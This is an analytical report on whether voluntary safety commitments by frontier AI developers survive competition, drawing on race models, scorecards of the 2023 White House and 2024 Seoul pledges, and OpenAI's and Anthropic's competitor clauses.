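# Whether voluntary industry safeguards can hold against commercial competition in AI development

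## What voluntary safeguards are, and why competition might wear them down

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, train AI models that are at or near the highest current level of capability. These models write software, answer expert questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the same abilities could help someone make a weapon or break into a network. Few jurisdictions have laws on how a developer must test such a model or when it must hold one back, so the companies have written most of the rules themselves. These rules are voluntary safeguards, which are safety measures that a company adopts though the law does not require them, and that it can change on its own.

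The companies also compete hard with one another. For more than a decade, some researchers have argued that this competition could gradually weaken safeguards, and others have answered that firms have business reasons to keep them.

### What the companies promise

Most of the promises appear in a company's safety policy, a published document that sets out which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and it originally proposed such policies.

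The central part of a safety policy is what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call an if-then commitment. If a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability the company has fixed in advance, the company must apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy sets its "High" threshold in biology at the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A model that reaches this threshold needs, before release, safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the higher "Critical" threshold needs them during development as well.

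The other promises depend on that structure. Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before customers get it, to show whether it has reached a threshold. Security measures protect the model's weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. Limits on release include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and offering it only to selected customers. Under a pause commitment, a company stops training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. Meta's policy, for example, is to stop developing a model that reaches the critical risk threshold if the company cannot reduce the risk. Disclosure means publishing some account of the tests and the reasoning behind a release.

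METR found release safeguards of some kind in all twelve policies and measures to protect model weights in eleven. Nine set conditions for holding back a release. Only eight set conditions for halting development, the promise that most directly slows a company down. All twelve allow for later revision.

Some promises are also much firmer than others. xAI promised to release its model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds, arguing that they are more flexible while the science is young. That argument is fair, but qualitative thresholds also make a broken promise harder to spot. Bengio and colleagues note that the policies typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds found in aviation or nuclear power.

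### Who writes them, who judges, and who can change them

A company that makes such a promise also interprets it. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may accept any remaining risk. Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves the final decision to its chief scientist, Microsoft to its executive officers, and the South Korean company Naver to its board.

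Companies also amend their policies internally. Under the Anthropic policy that METR examined, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with a separate body of trustees. The same policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its own procedures. Bengio and colleagues point out that the industry has no standard form for a full external audit, in which people the company does not employ examine its safety claims.

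Outside reviewers have criticized the policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that five leading developers' documents are fuller than before but still have "weak teeth", since some lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clear decision authority. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that some commitments appear to have weakened from one version to the next without clear justification. Where a company publishes no log of its changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

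Unlike a voluntary safeguard, a legal duty is set by a legislature or regulator, someone other than the company judges whether the company has met it, and the company does not choose the penalty for a breach. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, reviews AI-based medical devices before sale and can order a recall or withdraw a device's authorisation afterwards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares that regime with five other ways of governing AI and judges the voluntary commitments of frontier developers to have the weakest institutional design of the six. Those commitments were also the arrangement in operation for the most capable systems. The ratings are one analyst's judgments of a handful of cases, but other analysts would very likely agree about who can impose a penalty.

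A safeguard can be partly voluntary and partly required by law. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety policy and comply with it, but each company writes its own policy. The company may also change the policy if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Under such a law, a company can be penalized for violating its policy but is mostly free to weaken it.

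### The argument that competition wears safeguards away

The argument has three steps.

1. Safeguards cost time and money.
2. A firm that bears the cost alone loses ground to rivals that do not.
3. So safeguards survive only where they also pay.

Fauchet (2026) argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that "voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them." Anthropic has used a version of this argument to explain changes to its own safety policy.

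*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, states the argument more fully and includes most of the objections to it. It lists the costs of being careful as testing, data collection, research into social effects, and the revenue lost when a company declines to build a product. Delay may be the largest cost, because a company that gets to market first can lock in users who would find it a nuisance to switch, and can buy up scarce hardware, data and talent before others do.

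But delay hurts a company only if being first is worth a lot, which is uncertain. A company that arrives later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and see what regulators will allow. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and they say their paper analyzes the more pessimistic scenarios. The second step therefore depends on the market. If customers switch models every few months, the argument alone isn't enough to tell whether a three-month delay would matter little or make the leader lose everything.

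The third step is the most open to objection because of the word "only". Many people in companies care about avoiding harm for its own sake, and Askell and colleagues treat pure profit-seeking as a worst case that they do not find plausible. They add that treating companies as if they care only about profit can help make them that way.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers have together made unsafe products expensive for the seller. Those forces look weaker in AI. Customers can hardly judge how safe a model is, and the developer may not know either. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

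### A game with two firms

A simple game shows the conditions the argument depends on. Two firms each choose whether to keep full safeguards or cut them, without knowing the other's choice. If both keep them, each earns 3. If only one cuts, it gets ahead and earns 4, while the other earns 1. If both cut, neither gets ahead, their products are riskier, and each earns 2.

If the rival keeps its safeguards, a firm earns 4 by cutting its own and 3 by keeping them. If the rival cuts, the firm earns 2 by cutting and 1 by keeping. Cutting pays more either way, so both firms cut and earn 2 each, although they could have earned 3 each by keeping their safeguards. This is a collective action problem, in which each firm gains by cutting even though all would be better off if none did. Trusting the rival doesn't help, because a firm that is certain its rival will keep its safeguards still earns more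 by cutting.

Now change one thing at a time and leave the rest as it was.

| Version of the game | If the rival keeps safeguards: keep / cut | If the rival cuts them: keep / cut | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 / 4 | 1 / 2 | Always cut |
| Penalty of 2 for cutting | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 | Always keep |
| Customer premium of 1.5 for full safeguards | 4.5 / 4 | 2.5 / 2 | Always keep |
| Cutting alone earns 2.5 in place of 4 | 3 / 2.5 | 1 / 2 | Do as the rival does |

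The penalty of 2 reverses the outcome, but any penalty above 1 would do so, because cutting safeguards never gains a firm more than 1. Firms weigh the penalty they expect, so even a large fine may not deter them if detection is poor. If a regulator catches only half of the firms that cut safeguards, the expected penalty from a fine of 2 is 1, which leaves a firm indifferent.

The premium reverses the outcome without any government action. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a real source of this premium, in which a developer sells access to its model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run chatbots. A badly behaved chatbot costs the agencies money, so they will pay more for a safer one, and the developer has a reason to invest in safety even if it faces no liability or damage to its own reputation. The premium is most plausible for harms that fall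 on the customer. It is less clear that the same agencies would pay for protection against someone else using the model to design a pathogen.

The table assumes that customers pay extra to every firm with full safeguards. If they pay extra only to a firm that is safer than its rival, neither firm earns the premium when both are safe. A firm with a careful rival then gets 3 if it keeps its safeguards and 4 if it cuts them, so it cuts, while a firm with a careless rival keeps its safeguards because that gets it 2.5 instead of 2. The market ends up with one safe supplier and one fast one. That may suit customers, who can choose between them, but it does little for third parties, because the fast supplier still releases its model.

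In the last version, cutting alone earns only 2.5, perhaps because a small lead is not worth much. Each firm now does best by matching the other, so the outcome is stable if both keep safeguards or if both cut them. Which one happens depends on trust. If a firm puts the chance that its rival will keep safeguards at *p*, keeping earns 1 + 2*p* on average and cutting earns 2 + 0.5*p*, so keeping earns more when *p* is above two thirds. Two firms with identical payoffs and good intentions can still both cut if each sees only a 60 per cent chance that the other will keep its safeguards.

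Repeated play also weakens the incentive to cut safeguards. Suppose each firm keeps its safeguards as long as the other does, and cuts them permanently after any breach. A firm that cuts first earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. Restraint is then worthwhile if the firm values a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now. If the breach stays hidden for three rounds, that threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.79. Secrecy and impatience therefore both make restraint harder to sustain, and a firm that expects the next model to settle the whole contest has little reason to care about later rounds.

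### A race with one prize

The best-known formal model of such a contest, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), makes that assumption. Several teams race to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

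A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking, so when μ is large, skimping on safety gives a team little advantage.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case the cut makes its own project riskier by ε. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety. Nobody in the model is reckless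 or misinformed about the danger, and the winner suffers from a disaster like everyone else.

Armstrong and colleagues work out two further cases, one in which each team knows its own capability and one in which every team knows everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
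|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the danger in every column, except at higher values of μ when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. At μ = 4 and enmity 0.5, the risk is about 4.0 per cent with five teams and 4.7 per cent with two. The main finding is consistent with a more recent result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) shows that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

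Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing teams' capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous, because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety just enough to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead means a dangerous project. But when μ and enmity are both low, full public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

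This result does not show that frontier developers should keep their progress secret, because each team in the model chooses its safety level only once and so can use what it learns about a rival only to decide how much to gamble. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, a pattern in which neither firm gains by changing its behavior alone. If the risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research. In between, either pattern can sustain itself, much as in the version of the small game where the outcome depends on trust. In one worked example, the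 leader earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down while its rival races on, so it races. It would slow down if its rival would do the same after catching up.

Hidden capability is the danger in this setting because a firm has more to gain from abandoning its safeguards if it can build a lead in secret, before its rival can respond. Which model fits depends on whether AI development is a single race or a long series of releases. So far it has looked more like a series, but Askell and colleagues warn that if progress becomes fast enough, the series will start to resemble a single race.

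Experiments with people fit parts of this account. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of one such game. In each round, two companies choose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development is the better choice in any single round, whatever the other company does, and its downside comes only later, through accumulated risk. The company with more progress at the end wins a prize of 100. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human participants tended to make unsafe choices when they were behind, and that they responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Company boards may not behave like players in an idealised game, but the finding about falling behind is consistent with one version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which each team knows only its own capability and weaker teams choose less safety. This is a reason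 to watch the second and third firms in the market at least as closely as the first.

### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues accept that competition can produce a collective action problem and deny that firms are stuck with it. By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety. Firms can do that and still compete on everything else, which matters because competition law forbids many other agreements between rivals. A firm cooperates, on their account, when

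*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *p* is the chance it gives to the other firm's cooperation, *a* is its payoff if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it alone defects, and *d* if both defect. Five conditions follow from the formula. Cooperation is more likely when trust is high (*p*), when mutual restraint pays well (*a*), when being let down costs little (*b* is not too low), when exploiting a careful rival gains little (*c* is low), and when a general collapse of safeguards would hurt everyone (*d* is low).

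In the last version of the two-firm game, restraint was a firm's best reply only if it thought the chance of its rival's restraint was above two thirds. That threshold falls to one half if any one of the payoffs improves by half a point, meaning a rise in *a* or *b* or a fall in *c* or *d*. The same changes make no difference in the original game, where cutting remains the best reply. Small improvements therefore help only firms that are already close to cooperating.

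Askell and colleagues suggest correcting mistaken beliefs about how far rivals' interests diverge, joint research on safety problems, openness to outside scrutiny, and rewards or penalties tied to high standards. Openness matters most, since a promise that nobody can check does little to raise *p*. They also expect gains and losses of trust to be self-reinforcing, because a firm that visibly trusts its rival gives the rival a reason to trust it back, and visibly withdrawing that trust has the opposite effect.

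That is the mechanism behind both a "race to the bottom", in which rivals copy each other's weaker safeguards, and a "race to the top", in which they copy each other's stronger ones. Some policies could lead to either. Google DeepMind's, for example, allows the company to treat its security as adequate if it matches the level applied to other models of similar capability, so the standard rises or falls with security in the rest of the industry.

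The usual evidence for a race to the top is the spread of safety policies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, traces them from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR in late 2023 to more than a dozen developers about two years later. Companies did imitate each other quickly, but most of the later policies came after companies had pledged at a summit of governments to publish one, so it is hard to tell how much of the imitation was due to competition. Publishing a policy is also much easier than delaying a product. METR found that every policy can be revised and that a third set no condition for halting development, which fits a race to publish policies better than a race to exercise restraint.

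Askell and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their analysis: it sorts behaviour into cooperation and defection, while investment in safety comes in degrees. They add that agreements can be too unclear for anyone to say when a firm has broken them, and that a company may defect without meaning to. This is probably the largest gap between the theory and the industry, given how loosely many safety policies are worded.

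### What the later cases can test

Several of the assumptions above are matters of fact, including how much a firm loses by holding back. The argument depends on that loss being substantial, so a withheld model is informative only alongside what happened next to the company's customers, revenue and standing. A safeguard that a company lost nothing by keeping is weak evidence for either side, much weaker than a refusal that put a large contract at risk.

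Another question is whether firms respond to rivals at all. If they do, we would expect them to loosen their policies after a rival releases a model or loosens its own terms. Some policies now contain a competitor clause that makes this link explicit. The reasons a company gives deserve some caution, because management can blame rivals for a change it wanted anyway. The timing and text of the amendment are better evidence. Joint proposals to slow down can provide evidence about trust between companies, and the test is whether any company gave something up before the others had committed themselves.

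Penalties and detection need to be tested separately, because a law can set penalties without making violations easier to detect. A law's effect should therefore depend on whether evaluators can find out what a company has done before its next model replaces the last. The two-firm game also includes governments only as a source of fines. In practice, a government can be a customer that wants fewer limits, or a competitor, as in the rivalry between the United States and China. Either role changes the payoffs before the firms make any choice.

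## The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul pledges, and how far companies kept them

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the White House about how they would build AI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made the same promises that September, and Apple did in July 2024. In May 2024, sixteen companies made a second set of promises at a summit of governments in Seoul.

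### What the companies promised

The White House signers agreed to red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find dangerous abilities or behaviour, and to bring in outside experts for major releases. They also agreed to share information about risks with each other and with governments, guard the weights of unreleased models, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four promises were to mark AI-made sound and images so people can recognise them, report publicly on what each model can and cannot do, research risks to society, and use AI to work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

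The July text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Read literally, it required very little of a signer whose models never surpassed GPT-4. The September version used each company's own best model as the threshold instead. Both versions were to last until regulation covered the same issues.

The Seoul signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Their main promise was that each would publish a safety policy setting thresholds at which a model's severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

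Signers faced no penalty for doing nothing, as in the original version of the two-firm game, where there is no fine for cutting safeguards. Any action they took therefore had some other motive. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) add in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor the White House promises, and that only the promise on public reporting required companies to disclose anything to the public.

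The Seoul promise is easier to check because it only takes looking for a published policy. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) named three leading companies with a policy and counted 13 more that had signalled they would publish one by February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, later found twelve published policies, ten from the original sixteen signers and one each from Magic and Nvidia. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not published one, nor had 01.AI and Minimax, which SaferAI also counts as signers. IBM and Samsung appear on neither of SaferAI's lists.

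According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had no policy in June 2026, more than a year after it was due. A non-profit then gave Mistral a failing grade.

### Scoring the White House promises

Wang and colleagues cut the White House text into 30 excerpts and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. They answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 signers, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on about three quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the promises caused much of the disagreement.

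Companies scored an average of 53 per cent on the 30 questions. OpenAI scored highest with 25, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 4.

| Promise | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
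| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 23% |

The top score overstates how well companies did, because half the signers made no audio or image models and most of those got full marks for having nothing to label. Among the eight that did make such models, the average was still about 84 per cent, higher than for any other promise. Without this promise, the overall average falls from 53 to 47 per cent. Every question also counts equally, so a company could score 90 per cent without showing any evidence that it protects its model weights.

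Securing model weights matters because a stolen model runs without the company's filters or monitoring. The three criteria for weight security were whether a company kept its weights in a secure environment, had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three, and Amazon and Google each met one.

Nearly all the other companies scored zero on security. The study's text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no evidence, but its score tables give Palantir full marks. This discrepancy explains the gap between the 17 per cent average in the abstract and the 23 per cent average in the results. Security is the lowest-scoring area whichever average is used.

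Some of those zeros mean little, because several signers mostly do not train their own models and have few weights to steal. Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, although the promise still covered its unreleased ones. A detailed account of a company's defences could also help an attacker. But at least one company published something on each of the three questions, so some disclosure was safe.

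### What a low score can prove

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept a promise. For seven of the eight promises, the companies had never agreed to publish any, so a company could fully keep one of those promises and still score zero on it. Low scores do show that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had done what it said, even after going through hundreds of documents more than a year after most companies signed.

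Public reporting is different because the companies promised to publish. Only five of the 16 companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had reported safety evaluations. The missing reports from the other 11 are the study's strongest evidence of broken promises, but they are not proof, because a company that had released no model powerful enough to be covered owed no report.

High scores need to be interpreted with the same care. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government institute. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

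A company's score cannot show whether the pledge changed its behaviour. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better. If so, those companies would have done some of what they pledged anyway.

### Grading the safety policies

A company fulfils the main Seoul promise by publishing a policy, however weak. SaferAI therefore graded the content of all twelve policies against 65 criteria, most of them taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it organises its own decisions. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

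Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. Aviation is a demanding standard for an industry this young, and SaferAI calls its own benchmark aspirational, so we can't conclude much from the median alone. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, which is more informative because it shows that much of what the typical policy lacks is already in another company's policy.

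Companies outside the leading five hold the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, but SaferAI acknowledges that it is easier to write an ambitious promise if your models are too weak to trigger it. SaferAI also helped to write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

The policies share much the same weaknesses. Nine of the twelve have no process for finding kinds of risk that the company has not already listed. No policy scored as high as 25 per cent for defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could check. No company promises to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Most policies qualify the commitment to pause with words such as "as appropriate".

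xAI was one of two companies that rewrote their policies while SaferAI was grading them. In February 2025 it promised external red-team tests of its safeguards and, in some cases, immediate notice to law enforcement. By August it had dropped the promise of red-team tests and changed the promise to alert law enforcement to "may notify". An earlier draft had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests, and the final policy in August left them out. The sequence looks bad, though it does not prove that xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 exceeded them.

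In quieter edits, Google DeepMind removed a numerical example (a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress) from one threshold and replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own and, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, explained why at length.

### Where things stood in mid-2026

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index covers what companies do as well as their policies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, under 37 headings in six areas. It also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. The overall grade is the average of the six area grades on the American scale, where an A counts as 4 and a C as 2.

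| Company | White House promises, evidence to end of 2024 | Safety policy, graded by SaferAI | Summer 2026 index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (as Google) | 20% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No policy | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | No policy | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F (0.65) |
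| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No policy | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No policy | F (0.33) |

The most important finding in the index on whether promises last is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some of the new terms depend on what competitors do. One reviewer's claim that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety policies "across the board" does not fit the timeline well, because the OpenAI policy that the reviewers criticise on the same ground dates from April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change.

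The main objection to the index is that an advocacy group chose the questions and the graders. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several panel members share its worries. Some headings do reward agreement with the institute more than safe conduct. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

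Those two headings are a small part of one area out of six and, at equal weights, make up about a thirtieth of the total grade, so they can distort it only slightly. The existential safety area matters more, because no company got above a D+ there and a reader who thinks such risks are remote might ignore it. Without it, Anthropic's average rises to roughly 2.9, close to a B, and the order of the nine companies stays the same. The choice of graders therefore probably affects how bad the industry looks more than which company comes first. The finding on pause pledges depends least on the panel, because anyone can compare the old and new policies.

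Mistral made a different complaint to Axios, saying the index penalises its approach of releasing open-weight models, which lets businesses build in whatever controls they need. This is a fair point about some of the index's headings, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published the policy it promised in Seoul.

The grades may also do some good. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies. Tegmark is not neutral, but more than half of the companies now answer the survey, which at first drew almost no interest. However, xAI did not answer this time, for the first time.

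### Whether companies kept the cheap promises or the useful ones

Companies may have kept mainly the promises that cost little or helped sell their products. The 30 questions on the White House promises allow a rough test of this.

Public reporting gives the cleanest comparison, since a company could answer all seven of its questions in a single document. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also advertises the models. Fifteen said what the models should not be used for, which may also protect the company if a customer ignores the warning. Seven reported on risks to society and five on safety evaluations. Evaluations have to be run before they can be reported, but that extra work can't fully explain the low count, because Microsoft and Nvidia both documented internal red-teaming and still got no point for publishing safety evaluations.

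The number of companies sharing information also falls as the measure gets stricter. Every signer belonged to a forum, seven belonged to one that passes on information about risks, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the US government. There has been some progress since. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said its members had exchanged information about threats and vulnerabilities, but it did not say which members or what kind of incident. OpenAI, however, told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

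Lack of money explains only part of the companies' failure to keep their pledges. Apple, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce could easily afford to reward people who find flaws in their AI systems, yet all four scored zero on that promise. SaferAI's grades show a similar pattern across more areas of safety policy. The widest gap between the typical policy (20 per cent) and the best existing practice (75 per cent) is in governance, which includes risk officers, board committees and internal audit. Banks have had these for decades, and they need no new science. Their main drawback for a company is that they give someone other than the chief executive a chance to find a problem or delay a launch. That doesn't explain every failure, since none of the 16 companies met the criterion on helping citizens understand AI, which wouldn't delay a launch.

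Neither explanation fits the security of model weights. The weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so developers have a selfish reason to keep this promise, yet it has the lowest score. The most likely explanation is that the leading developers do protect their weights but see no benefit in describing how. Nearly all the safety policies promise such protection, and SaferAI found that the best commitments on security are much more precise than the best ones on preventing misuse. If this explanation is right, the scores partly measure what companies like to publish, and only the comparison within public reporting avoids this problem.

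The companies that compete hardest at the frontier also kept their White House promises best, as far as the public can tell. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten signers averaged 41. This doesn't fit well with the view that competition simply weakens promises. Governments, journalists and job applicants watch these six more closely, and the six probably benefit more from a reputation for care. But few of the White House promises required a company to delay a product. Four of the six have since weakened their promises to pause, which are easy to keep until a dangerous model is ready and a rival is close behind.

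## Safety policies that loosen when rivals do: OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies both depend partly on how other developers behave. In April 2025 OpenAI added a competitor clause, a provision that lets a company change its safeguards according to what rivals do. Anthropic adopted a narrow competitor clause in 2023 and widened it in 2024. In February 2026 it rewrote its whole policy, arguing that no company can keep the risks low by itself.

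### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the company's safety policy, sets High and Critical thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It covers only very large harms, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The competitor clause appears under the heading "Marginal risk", which is the danger that one company's model adds to whatever other models already create. Suppose another developer builds or releases a model that reaches one of the thresholds, without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. Strict safeguards on OpenAI's own model then prevent less harm, because an attacker can use the other one. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area if it meets four conditions:

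- it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did;
- it judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm;
- it acknowledges the change publicly;
- its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to back this up.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. The policy itself also covers a rival that has only developed one. Outsiders can test a released model, but OpenAI would struggle to confirm what protections surround a model that a competitor keeps in-house.

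OpenAI can most easily meet the condition about overall risk when that risk is already high. If a rival's model already helps anyone attack a power grid, a second such model adds little risk, and OpenAI could truthfully report that loosening its own safeguards made hardly any difference.

The requirement to stay above the rival is a stronger limit. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a rival at 5, OpenAI could drop to just above 5. A rival with the same clause could not drop lower in response, because OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two. Two companies with this clause therefore can't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. But a third company without the clause could set a low standard that both of the others then approach, so the level of protection would depend on the least careful company with a dangerous model.

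The clause might also discourage rivals from cutting safeguards, because it is in effect a public threat to respond in kind. Such threats sustain restraint in the repeated two-firm game. The threat only works on a rival that would lose something if OpenAI loosened its safeguards, such as a lead gained by skipping tests. It is also mild, since OpenAI promises to remain the more careful company.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after publication, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's earlier rule barred it from releasing any model above "medium" risk. In the new version, OpenAI dropped that rating and judges whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

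That phrase also lets rivals' conduct influence OpenAI's decisions in another way. When the company's internal safety group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. None of the four conditions applies to this judgment, so OpenAI could accept weaker safeguards because a rival's model is already available, without ever announcing that it had done so. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the policy, objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI specifies no level of assurance. Outsiders who don't know how much protection counts as sufficient can't tell when OpenAI has started to accept less.

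### What OpenAI did at its highest threshold

The clause still appears to be in force. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties and described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August it announced that it would "evolve" the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported this as a rewrite. OpenAI had apparently not published a replacement by early December.

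A model called Astra has been the framework's hardest test so far. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and in 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified any.

According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also required new monitoring, which uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute it monitors. Smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical,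 reported that the large run had restarted on 28 August, and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release.

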